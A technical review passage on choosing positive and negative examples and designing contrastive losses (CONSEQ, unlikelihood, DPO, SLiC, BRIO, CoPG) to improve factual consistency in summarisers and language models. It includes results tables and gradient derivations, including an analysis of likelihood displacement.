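One CONSEQ experiment suggests that the gains do not come only from the difference in style between human and machine writing. When Nan and colleagues sorted by ROUGE instead of QUALS, factual consistency fell below that of the likelihood-trained model. If the style difference were enough to produce the gains, sorting by either metric should have worked. A more direct test, which the paper does not report, would have taken both sets from the model's samples, with the best of the six as the positive and the worst as the negative.

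Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, ran a comparison of this kind with chatbots. They trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a contrastive method that uses one positive and one negative output per input, and varied where the two outputs came from. In one dataset, the positive always came from Gemma-2-9B and the negative always from Mistral-7B, a weaker model. A second dataset contained the same pairs of answers, but a reward model decided which of the two was the positive. In a third, both answers came from the model in training, which wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The numbers below are win rates in percent against versions of GPT-4 on two chat benchmarks, the first adjusted for answer length:

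| Training data | Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | Llama-2-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.2-1B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.6 | 8.9 | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| Positive always from Gemma | 13.3 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 14.9 |
| Same pairs, sorted by reward | 14.1 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| Model's own answers, sorted by reward | 22.4 | 16.7 | 22.8 | 18.9 |

Training with positives always from Gemma left the models below their starting point on six of eight scores, counting two measures that the table leaves out. The models also picked up superficial habits from the positives, such as using more emojis. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini list the most prominent differences between each Llama-2 model's answers before and after training. For the model trained with the fixed sources, 19% of the differences were improvements in relevant qualities such as helpfulness, compared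 with 30% for the model trained on its own answers.

This doesn't apply directly to CONSEQ. The reward model scored Mistral's answer higher than Gemma's about 30% of the time, so the fixed-source dataset also contained many wrong labels. CONSEQ should have fewer wrong labels because it checks the scores of both summaries. But the difference in style between a journalist and a summariser could well be larger than the difference between two chatbots.

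*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) avoids the problem by using only summaries written by a language model. GPT-4o marks any passages that the source does not support. Summaries with no marked passages become positives, and the rest become negatives.

### Corrupted references

Researchers have also made negatives by planting errors in references, which keeps much of the human author's wording. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) compared several ways of doing this on the two CONSEQ datasets. One of their references reported that a short-eared owl found emaciated in Flintshire was recovering. The table shows the negative each method produced from this reference, along with the factual consistency on XSum of two summarisers trained with such negatives, as measured by QuestEval, another question-answering metric.

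| Negatives | The owl was... | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood training) | | 33.09 | 32.50 |
| Swap a name for another from the article | found emaciated in Bettisfield | 33.30 | 33.09 |
| Blank out a name and let BART fill the gap | found emaciated in a field in South Yorkshire | 33.32 | 33.09 |
| Blank out a whole relation | found dead in London | 33.35 | 33.06 |
| Cut the text before a name and let a summariser finish it | found emaciated in Nottinghamshire | 33.15 | 33.09 |
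| Cut the text before a relation | found in the grounds of a former coal mine | 33.22 | 33.16 |
| Use the system's own low-confidence summaries | a golden owl, found injured in Lancashire | 33.35 | 33.21 |

The last method uses system summaries as negatives rather than corrupting a reference. Cao and Wang chose a summary if the model had given a low probability to the start of any name or number in it, because they had noticed that models tend to give low probabilities to names they make up. In one summary, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", a first name that was missing from the article but correct.

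These low-confidence summaries gave the highest score for PEGASUS and tied for the highest for BART, but the differences between methods are tiny. Human judges saw a clearer effect on XSum, where they rated the BART model trained with these negatives as more consistent than the likelihood-trained one for 31.3% of articles and less consistent for 7.0%. Cao and Wang also tried simpler negatives, the other summaries in the same training batch. With these, judges rated the model more consistent for 21.7% of XSum articles and less consistent for 10.3%. On CNN/DailyMail, the batch negatives did as well as the low-confidence summaries (20.7% better and 2.3% worse, against 20.0% and 2.3%). Negatives that mimic a system's own mistakes therefore seem to matter more on XSum, where models invent more.

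The choice of words to corrupt also matters. In *CO2Sum*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for the words that carry the facts by deleting parts of a reference and measuring how well a language model could still predict a related sentence of the article. They replaced those words with similar ones from the article. Training BART with these negatives raised its QAGS score on CNN/DailyMail from 70.2 to 72.8. Replacing names raised it to 72.2, and random replacements raised it only to 70.7.

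Corrupting reference summaries can also introduce a difference in style. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used a language model to replace names in the summaries with false ones and then rewrite some sentences to add unsupported information. They warn that if the rewriting changes the style too much, the summariser learns to copy the style of the positives instead of their accuracy. Their results with a 0.5-billion-parameter model fit this. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a consistency score of 0.73. Adding DPO with false names and light rewriting raised it to 0.77, but with false names and heavy rewriting it fell to 0.71. False names alone also gave 0.71, so keeping negatives very close to the reference is not enough either.

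Using three corrupted versions of each summary as negatives instead of one did not help the small model, which scored between 0.73 and 0.74 depending on how the loss combined them. DPO's advantage over fine-tuning disappeared as models grew, and at 7 billion parameters both scored 0.96.

### Varying only the selection

In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked which candidates to pick from a large pool. They kept the model, the loss and the pool the same and changed only the rule for choosing candidates. The texts were hospital notes, chemistry papers and biomedical papers, with average lengths from about 3,000 to 8,000 tokens, much longer than news articles. The model was PRIMERA, a summariser for long documents, which they had first fine-tuned by likelihood training.

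In the experiments on factual consistency, each document had 66 candidates. The positives were the reference and five GPT-3 paraphrases of it. The other 60 were copies of the reference, corrupted by swapping names and numbers or by removing text and filling the gaps. Each rule picked two positives and two negatives, because the GPU's memory could hold only four long summaries. The results below are changes from the fine-tuned model, in standard deviations of a combined score. "Relevance" measures overlap with the reference.

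| Rule for choosing candidates | Consistency, hospital | Consistency, chemistry | Consistency, biomedical | Consistency, average | Relevance, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 | −0.104 |
| Average quality | 0.160 | 0.037 | 0.169 | 0.122 | −0.116 |
| Largest gap in consistency | 0.313 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.114 | −0.166 |
| Smallest gap in consistency | 0.297 | 0.112 | 0.039 | 0.149 | −0.074 |
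| Most varied wording | 0.290 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.121 | −0.058 |
| Least varied wording | 0.315 | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.170 | −0.041 |
| Easy: likely positives, unlikely negatives | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 | −0.013 |
| Hard: unlikely positives, likely negatives | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 | −0.050 |
| Positives that copy more than negatives | 0.278 | 0.046 | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.017 |

The hard rule, which picks the negatives that are most probable under the fine-tuned model, did best on average, and the easy rule did worst. This makes sense because lowering the probability of an error has little effect if the model rarely makes it. Across all the rules on the chemistry papers, consistency improved more when the positives were less probable under that model relative to the negatives (a correlation of −0.91).

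The advantage didn't hold on the hospital notes, where the hard and easy rules were practically tied and several others did much better. The hard rule also picks unlikely positives, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the negatives. Adams and colleagues claim only to have found trends, not causes. Their loss, like CLIFF's, compares the model's internal representations of the summaries, whereas CONSEQ uses the summaries' probabilities. Choosing the largest gap in consistency did slightly worse than choosing at random, and it is close to what CONSEQ does when it pairs top references with the worst samples.

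For relevance, Adams and colleagues used a different source of candidates, one with no human text at all. PRIMERA and a second model, LongT5, each wrote ten summaries of every document by diverse beam search. Each rule chose four of the 20, and the loss trained PRIMERA to give them probabilities in the same order as their relevance scores. These are the average changes over the three kinds of text:

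| Rule for choosing candidates | Relevance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.110 | 0.068 |
| Best and worst | 0.117 | −0.005 |
| Average quality | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| Worst only | 0.100 | −0.027 |
| Best only | 0.098 | 0.023 |
| Largest gaps in relevance | 0.110 | 0.077 |
| Smallest gaps in relevance | 0.067 | −0.007 |
| Most varied wording | 0.114 | −0.009 |
| Least varied wording | 0.082 | −0.020 |
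| Top of the search ranking | 0.128 | 0.031 |
| Top and bottom of the search ranking | 0.106 | −0.009 |
| Bottom of the search ranking | 0.062 | 0.069 |
| Longest | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Shortest | 0.085 | 0.106 |

For this goal, large gaps between the candidates helped and small ones hurt. The candidates' overall quality mattered little, since the four worst summaries worked about as well as the four best. Candidates that the model already ranked highly worked best. Unlike in the consistency experiments, training went better when the model's ranking already mostly agreed with the metric's. Adams and colleagues could not tell whether this difference came from the goal or from the loss.

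Relevance and consistency also conflict. Eight of the nine rules for consistency lowered relevance. Chemists on the research team checked abstracts generated for 25 papers and found that those from the fine-tuned model averaged 3.24 errors, compared with 3.10 after training for relevance and 1.90 after training with the hard rule for consistency. But they ranked the last group least relevant. Some of the drop in errors may come from shorter abstracts. Consistency generally fell as summaries got longer, and in the one example that the paper discusses in detail, the most consistent abstract was much shorter than the others.

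Adams and colleagues also found that the models' summaries scored higher on consistency than the human references. For the chemistry papers, the averages were 0.85 for PRIMERA and 0.76 for the references. The models copied much longer stretches of the source, and copied text tends to score higher on these metrics. A procedure that always takes its positives from the references, as CONSEQ does, may therefore miss the candidates its own metric would rate highest.

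### Choosing pairs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly takes negatives from the model being trained. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) describes a way to elicit a model's typical errors by switching off 100 retrieval heads, the parts of the network that fetch information from the supplied documents, and collecting the unfaithful answers. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B each became more faithful when trained on their own errors than on the other's. This result, from a different method and much larger models, supports the finding of Adams and colleagues about likely negatives.

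Developers differ on where the positives should come from. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a recipe similar to CONSEQ's, in which the positives are the highest-scoring responses from a pool of language models and the negatives come only from the TeleChat models. The positives and negatives can therefore still differ in style, although models wrote both. By contrast, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes taking both from the same model. The model writes four responses to each prompt, another language model scores them, and the best and worst form a pair. The developers dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to write longer or shorter answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also pairs the best with the worst, but for chains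 of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, scored by how faithful the reasoning is. As with CONSEQ, the pairs are fixed before training because the metric takes a lot of computation.

There is also no agreement on how far apart the two outputs' scores should be. The TeleChat developers required a difference of at least 2 points. For one stage of training on reasoning, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead compares solutions that follow the same strategy and favours pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.15, so that the model learns from small improvements in individual steps.

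Huang and Goyal offer a way to combine these aims. They divide the difference in reward by a measure of how much the two outputs differ overall:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r^+ - r^-) - 0.5}{e + d + 1}$$

Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the rewards of the positive and negative outputs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The edit distance $e$ is the number of token changes needed to turn one output into the other, and $d$ is the difference between their log probabilities under the starting model. A pair scores high if the two outputs are similar but one has a much higher reward.

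Choosing pairs by this ratio instead of by reward alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 22.8% to 24.8% when both outputs came from the model itself. With one output from Gemma and one from Mistral, the win rate rose from 20.0% to 24.5%, so using the ratio made up for most of the disadvantage of using two sources. When Huang and Goyal left the reward out of the ratio and chose pairs of Llama-2-7B's own answers only by similarity, the model's win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% with the full ratio.

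## Losses that raise one set and lower the other

The last step of CONSEQ can use ordinary likelihood training for the positive outputs. The negative outputs are harder to handle, because the loss must lower their likelihood strongly enough to have an effect, but not so strongly that it risks ruining the model. Taken literally, the formula in the CONSEQ paper lowers it far too weakly.

### The CONSEQ loss

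With $S^+$ for the positive set and $S^-$ for the negative set, Nan and colleagues minimise

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{s \in S^+}\left[\log p_\theta(s \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \in S^-}\left[\log\left(1 - p_\theta(s \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The first term is a likelihood loss on the positive set. The second term shrinks as the negatives become less probable and would reach zero if they became impossible. The two terms have equal weight.

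A second version also uses the size of the reward:

$$L_w = -\mathbb{E}_{s \in S^+}\left[r(s,x) \log p_\theta(s \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \in S^-}\left[(1 - r(s,x)) \log\left(1 - p_\theta(s \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the QUALS score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the training examples. A positive that scores 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9, and a negative that scores 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8. The weighted loss helped less than the unweighted one. On XSum, it raised the likelihood-trained model's QAGS score from 29.8 to 31.4, while the unweighted loss raised it to 34.4. The paper doesn't explain this, but QUALS is noisy, so it may separate very good summaries from very bad ones more reliably than it measures how good each one is.

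### The strength of the negative term

The effect of the second term depends on its gradient. Writing $p$ for $p_\theta(s \mid x)$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log(1 - p) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{1 - p} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\, \nabla_\theta \log p$$

An update therefore lowers the log probability of a negative with weight $p/(1-p)$, while it raises that of a positive with weight 1.

Suppose a negative summary has probability $e^{-20}$. A summary of 20 tokens has this probability if each token has probability 0.37, and so does a summary of 60 tokens at 0.72 each. The weight is then

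$$\frac{e^{-20}}{1 - e^{-20}} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about two billionths. It would take nearly 500 million such negatives to match one positive, far more than CONSEQ's negative sets contained. If $p$ is the probability of a whole summary, the negative term does almost nothing.

The experiments suggest that the term had an effect. When Nan and colleagues trained on the positives alone, the QAGS score was 31.9 on XSum and 83.8 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 34.4 and 84.8 with both terms. With a weight of two billionths, the scores should have differed only by chance between training runs.

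The likely explanation is that the code applied the formula to each token separately. The documentation of the released code, Amazon Science's *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, supports this, because the training scripts have "unlikelihood" in their names and unlikelihood training works token by token. But the documentation doesn't give the loss, so the explanation is unconfirmed. Dividing the log probability of each summary by its length would also have made the negative term large enough to matter.

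### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, were trying to stop language models from writing dull and repetitive text. Their method adds a penalty on unwanted tokens to ordinary likelihood training. Applied to every token of a negative output $y^-$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\right)$$

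Each token's weight is now $p_t/(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of that token alone. At $p_t = 0.37$ the weight is 0.58, comparable to the weight of 1 on a positive.

The weight grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches 1, but the update doesn't. The derivative of $\log p_t$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p_t$, so the penalty pushes that logit down by

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} \times (1 - p_t) = p_t$$

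The push is never greater than 1, and it fades as the token becomes improbable.

Gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the likelihood loss, is a more direct way to lower a probability. It pushes the token's logit down by $1 - p_t$, so it pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely. A token with probability 0.001 gets a push of 0.999 from gradient ascent and 0.001 from the unlikelihood penalty. The gradient-ascent loss also has no minimum, because a log probability has no lower bound.

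*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* compares the two on four language models, using only the tokens that GPT-4o marked as unsupported by the source. The loss weights these tokens by $\varepsilon$ and the summaries without errors by $1 - \varepsilon$. The table shows the consistency scores, out of 5, that GPT-4o gave the models' summaries of chat conversations.

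| Model | Good summaries only | With gradient ascent ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) | With unlikelihood ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 |

Gradient ascent worked only at a weight of 0.01. Larger weights made the summaries worse and eventually incoherent, whereas unlikelihood training still helped at 0.7. GPT-4o both marked the training errors and judged the results, which may favour models that learned its standards. Unlikelihood training was also ahead on AlignScore, a separate metric, for three of the four models, and tied for the fourth.

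A third method in the same comparison fine-tunes one copy of the model on good summaries and another on bad ones, with no special loss for the bad ones. It then adds part of the first copy's parameter change to the original model and subtracts part of the second copy's. This did slightly better than unlikelihood training on the two larger models but worse on the smallest.

Marking the wrong tokens avoids a problem that arises when a loss penalises every token of a negative. The true and false summaries of the Ebola story both begin "The Ebola vaccine was". If one is the positive and the other the negative, the loss on each of these shared tokens is

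$$-\log p_t - \log(1 - p_t)$$

which is smallest at $p_t = 0.5$. If the model gave "vaccine" a probability of 0.95 after "The Ebola", training would lower it, although the word is right in both summaries. A smaller weight on the negative term reduces the damage. With a weight of 0.1, the best value for $p_t$ is 0.91. CONSEQ gives both terms equal weight, but a journalist's summary and the model's own probably share few opening words, so this may not have mattered much there.

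### Losses on the gap between two outputs

If the loss depends only on the difference between the log probabilities of the good and bad outputs, opening words that both outputs share don't affect it, because their contributions cancel. Several widely used methods have this kind of loss.

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which dates from 2022, asks for the positive $y^+$ to be more probable than the negative $y^-$ by some margin $\delta$:

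$$L_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\left(0,\; \delta - \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right) - \lambda \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The first term raises the positive and lowers the negative, each with weight 1, until the gap reaches $\delta$. After that, it has no effect. The second term is ordinary likelihood training on the reference $y^*$, with weight $\lambda$.

BRIO, a summarisation method from the same year, applies this idea to a whole list of candidates, sorted by a metric from the best, $y_1$, to the worst:

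$$L_{\text{BRIO}} = \sum_{i < j} \max\left(0,\; f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j - i)\lambda\right), \qquad f(y) = \frac{\log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of a candidate and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the score corrects for it. The required margin between two candidates' scores grows with the distance between them in the ranking. A candidate in the middle of the list is a negative against better ones and a positive against worse ones. BRIO adds likelihood training on the reference.

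DPO, the method behind many of the chatbot experiments on choosing pairs, replaces the fixed margin with a smooth curve and compares the model with its starting point $p_{\text{ref}}$. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the gap has grown since training began:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

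The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The positive and the negative both get the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at $\beta/2$ and slowly falls towards zero as the gap widens.

None of these losses uses the size of the reward. When the preferred program passes every unit test, DPO treats a rejected program that passes 90% of the tests and one that doesn't run as equally bad.

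### Contrastive Policy Gradient

Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, proposed a loss that does use the size of the reward. CoPG, as they call it, uses the same penalised reward $R(y)$ as many versions of REINFORCE, which is the metric's reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For two outputs of the same input, the loss is the squared difference between their penalised rewards:

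$$L_{\text{CoPG}} = \left(R(y^+) - R(y^-)\right)^2 = \left(r(y^+,x) - r(y^-,x) - \beta\Delta\right)^2$$

The loss is zero when $\Delta = (r(y^+,x) - r(y^-,x))/\beta$, so CoPG trains the model to widen each gap in proportion to the difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a program that passes every test (reward 1) should gain 8 units of log probability relative to one that passes a fifth of them (reward 0.2), and 10 units relative to one that passes none.

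A gradient step raises the probability of the positive output and lowers that of the negative output, both with weight $R(y^+) - R(y^-)$ up to a constant factor. If the gap overshoots its target, the weight changes sign and the update narrows the gap.

The table compares the weight each method puts on the negative as the negative becomes less probable and the positive's probability stays fixed. Both outputs have 20 equally probable tokens and start with probability $e^{-20}$. The rewards are 1 and 0, $\beta$ is 0.1 and SLiC's margin is 5.

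| Loss | Weight on the negative | Negative at $e^{-20}$ | At $e^{-30}$ | At $e^{-40}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSEQ, whole output | $p/(1-p)$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Unlikelihood, each token | $p_t/(1-p_t)$ | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SLiC | 1 until the gap reaches $\delta$, then 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
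| CoPG | $r(y^+,x) - r(y^-,x) - \beta\Delta$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The learning rate can compensate for a constant difference between rows, such as DPO's small numbers. How the weight changes during training matters more. BRIO's weights switch on and off like SLiC's, but BRIO uses a separate margin for each pair and corrects for length.

CoPG has a theoretical guarantee that DPO lacks for arbitrary rewards. The model that maximises the average penalised reward is

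$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y,x)/\beta}$$

Flet-Berliac and colleagues proved that this same model is CoPG's only optimum, whatever mixture of sources the outputs came from, as long as those sources could produce every output the starting model could. CoPG doesn't require the probability of each output under its source, so the pairs can include text written by people.

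They illustrated this with a choice among three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ and equal starting probabilities, the best model would choose them with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The training data consisted of 10,000 pairs that mostly contained the worst option. CoPG reached the right probabilities. Applying the REINFORCE update to the same data without a baseline made the model worse than it was at the start. Subtracting the model's exact average reward helped, but the resulting probabilities were still wrong. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that also uses a squared loss but only takes into account which output is better, also reached the wrong probabilities.

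A larger test trained Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts, using a fixed set of summary pairs and a reward model. CoPG reached the highest average reward on new posts, followed by IPO and then DPO. The same reward model supplied the training scores and the final scores, so the result shows that CoPG is good at raising a given reward, but not that people prefer its summaries. The experiment also left out methods that train on fresh samples, such as REINFORCE.

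Other developers have since used CoPG. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to train on ratings from a judge model, partly because CoPG accepts such ratings directly and, unlike PPO, doesn't need a critic.

The largest documented use is in Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model with 111 billion parameters. Cohere used CoPG whenever it trained the model on a reward, both with fixed datasets and with fresh samples. For $k$ outputs of the same input, the loss adds up all the pairs:

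$$L = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{i > j} \left(R(y_i) - R(y_j)\right)^2$$

For code, the reward was the fraction of unit tests that a program passed, or −1 if the answer contained no valid code. Although the CoPG loss is theoretically sound, Cohere evidently still needed safeguards to keep this training stable. The company started from an average of several fine-tuned models, mixed in steps of ordinary likelihood training on high-quality code, and averaged the result with the model from before CoPG training.

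### When the good output also becomes less likely

A loss on the gap between the log probabilities of the good and bad outputs can improve even if the good output becomes less probable, as long as the bad output's log probability falls further. Suppose the good output's log probability falls from −20 to −22 and the bad output's falls from −21 to −30. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting model as the reference, the DPO loss improves from 0.69 to 0.40, although the good output is about one-seventh as likely as before.

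*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It occurred even when researchers used DPO to train a model on a single prompt with a pair of one-token answers. When the two answers had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred answer.

A model with a single parameter $h$ shows how this can happen. Suppose it can answer a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", whose logits are $h$, $2h$ and $-h$. The parameter measures how strongly the model leans towards denial. DPO trains it to prefer "No" to "Never", starting from $h = 0$. The only way to widen the gap is to lower $h$:

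| Answer | Logit | Probability at $h = 0$ | Probability at $h = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (positive) | $h$ | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| "Never" (negative) | $2h$ | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| "Yes" | $-h$ | 0.33 | 0.84 |

"No" is now nearly three times as likely as "Never", as the loss demanded, but the model usually answers "Yes".

The same reasoning works for a model with many parameters. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two log probabilities. A small step of a gap loss moves the parameters in the direction $g^+ - g^-$, which changes the positive's log probability in proportion to

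$$g^+ \cdot (g^+ - g^-) = \lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-$$

The gap changes in proportion to $\lVert g^+ - g^- \rVert^2$, which is never negative. The positive output becomes less likely whenever $g^+ \cdot g^-$ exceeds $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2$, which means the two gradients point in similar directions and the negative output's gradient is longer. In the example, the gradients at the start are 1/3 for "No" and 4/3 for "Never".

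If every output had its own independent logit, as in the three-output example for REINFORCE, a small DPO step would always raise the positive output's probability. Displacement in DPO therefore happens because a network uses the same parameters for many outputs.

Similar pairs help a model learn the right difference, as Huang and Goyal found when they selected pairs that were alike but had very different rewards. But their two gradients are also the most likely to point the same way. This might explain why Lakara and colleagues got slightly worse consistency from DPO than from ordinary fine-tuning when their negatives differed from the good summaries only in a few false names.

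*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports displacement with ordinary preference data as well. After DPO, both the preferred and the rejected answers were much less probable than after fine-tuning, including on held-out test prompts.

A second cause is the effect that lowering one output has on the others, which Ren and Sutherland called the squeezing effect in a 2025 study of how fine-tuning changes a language model's predictions. When gradient ascent lowers one token, it raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most probable token gains the most. Suppose the most probable token has probability 0.90, and a good alternative and a bad one have 0.05 each. One gradient-ascent step of size 1 on the bad token reduces it to 0.008, but also reduces the good token to 0.023 and raises the most probable token to 0.97. An unlikelihood step of the same size reduces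 the good token only to 0.048, because unlikelihood gives so little weight to an improbable negative. TOPR, the off-policy version of REINFORCE from Le Roux and colleagues, also gives less weight to negatives as they become improbable.

*Unintentional Unalignment* acknowledges that displacement is not always harmful. Most articles have many good summaries, and a model can move probability from the positive to other good summaries without getting worse. A developer can't tell from the loss alone whether the probability went to good summaries or bad ones. When Flet-Berliac and colleagues set $\beta$ too low in CoPG, the reward of newly generated summaries dropped, but the loss on held-out data didn't reveal the problem. Displacement could explain this, though they didn't test whether it was the cause.

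CoPG's guarantee doesn't rule out displacement in practice. If the data contains only two outputs for an input and the target gap is 10, the loss is zero when the positive gains 5 units of log probability and the negative loses 5, but also when the positive loses 2 and the negative loses 12. The loss would determine the probability of each output only with data on all possible outputs, whose probabilities must sum to one.

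The simplest remedy is to add a likelihood term for the positive or the reference, so that the loss rises if that output becomes less likely. SLiC and BRIO include such a term, and Cohere's extra steps of likelihood training serve a similar purpose. In the one-parameter example with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO initially lowers $h$ with a gradient of size 0.05, and a likelihood term with weight $\lambda$ raises it with a gradient of size $\lambda/3$. The term prevents the fall only if $\lambda$ is more than 0.15, and then "Never" becomes more likely too, because a single parameter can't separate the two answers. A large network has more capacity to raise one answer while lowering the other.

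*DPO-Shift* instead multiplies the negative's term in the loss by a factor $c$ below 1. The positive's log probability then changes in proportion to $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - c\, g^+ \cdot g^-$, so it rises if $c$ is small enough. However, the gap between the two log probabilities usually widens more slowly.

CONSEQ's loss includes a likelihood term that keeps the weight on positives at 1 however wide the gap between positives and negatives becomes, whereas DPO's weight on the positive shrinks along with its weight on the negative. In CONSEQ's token-by-token version, a negative that resembles the positive can still lower the positive's probability, but a developer could see this because the loss on the positive set would rise.

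## How the contrastive update departs from the true gradient

When an output can only be right or wrong, the gradient of the expected reward is a contrast between good and bad outputs. CONSEQ's update resembles this gradient. Its differences from the gradient make training less noisy, but they also pull the model towards the human references and away from other outputs that would score just as well.

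### The true gradient as a contrast

Nan and colleagues explained the resemblance by considering REINFORCE with rewards of 0 or 1 and a second output's reward as the baseline. REINFORCE then raises the sample's log probability with weight 1 if the sample succeeds and the second output fails, and lowers it with weight 1 if the reverse happens. They called these two cases analogous to the two terms of their loss.

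Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, give an exact relation. Let $q$ be the model's success rate on an input, which is the total probability of all outputs with reward 1. The expected reward $J$ is then simply $q$. Let $\bar g_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own successes, and $\bar g_-$ the average over its failures. REINFORCE averages the reward times this gradient, and failures have a reward of 0, so

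$$\nabla_\theta J = q\, \bar g_+$$

The average gradient over all outputs is zero, as in the proof that a baseline adds no bias:

$$q\, \bar g_+ + (1-q)\, \bar g_- = 0$$

Subtracting $q$ times the second equation from the first changes nothing and gives the contrast:

$$\nabla_\theta J = q\,\bar g_+ - q\left(q\,\bar g_+ + (1-q)\,\bar g_-\right) = q(1-q)\left(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\right)$$

In the example with three outputs, A and C succeed and B fails, so $q = 0.3$. The average gradient over the successes is 0.47 for A's logit, −0.70 for B's and 0.23 for C's. The gradient for the one failure is −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. Subtracting the failure gradient from the success average gives 0.67, −1.00 and 0.33, and multiplying by $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ gives the 0.14, −0.21 and 0.07 found earlier.

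A contrastive method would therefore follow the true gradient if it sampled from the current model, averaged over successes and failures separately, and weighted the difference between the two averages by $q(1-q)$.

### Six departures in CONSEQ

CONSEQ uses a human reference as the positive example instead of an average over the model's own successes. This favours the reference's wording over other good outputs, but it also gives CONSEQ a positive example from the start, even when the model almost never produces a good output itself. The references are probably the largest source of both the update's bias and its stability.

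CONSEQ uses the worst of six samples as the negative instead of an average failure. Suppose 5% of a model's summaries contain a gross error that always gets the lowest score. The chance that at least one of six samples contains it is $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%, so CONSEQ would pick this error about five times as often as the model makes it. As a result, it would pick milder, more common errors less often. But the worst of six is much more likely than a single sample to be a real failure, which reduces the noise. If half of a model's summaries are good, all six samples would be good for only one document in 64.

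CONSEQ also freezes its sets. This avoids the noise of fresh sampling, but the model keeps training against its old mistakes and not the new ones it makes. Even the first samples don't quite follow the model's probabilities, because they come from top-k sampling. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that policy gradients are unbiased only with standard sampling.

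The fourth departure is that CONSEQ drops the factor $q(1-q)$. What remains, $\bar g_+ - \bar g_-$, is the exact gradient of a different objective, the log odds of success:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, q}{q(1-q)} = \bar g_+ - \bar g_-$$

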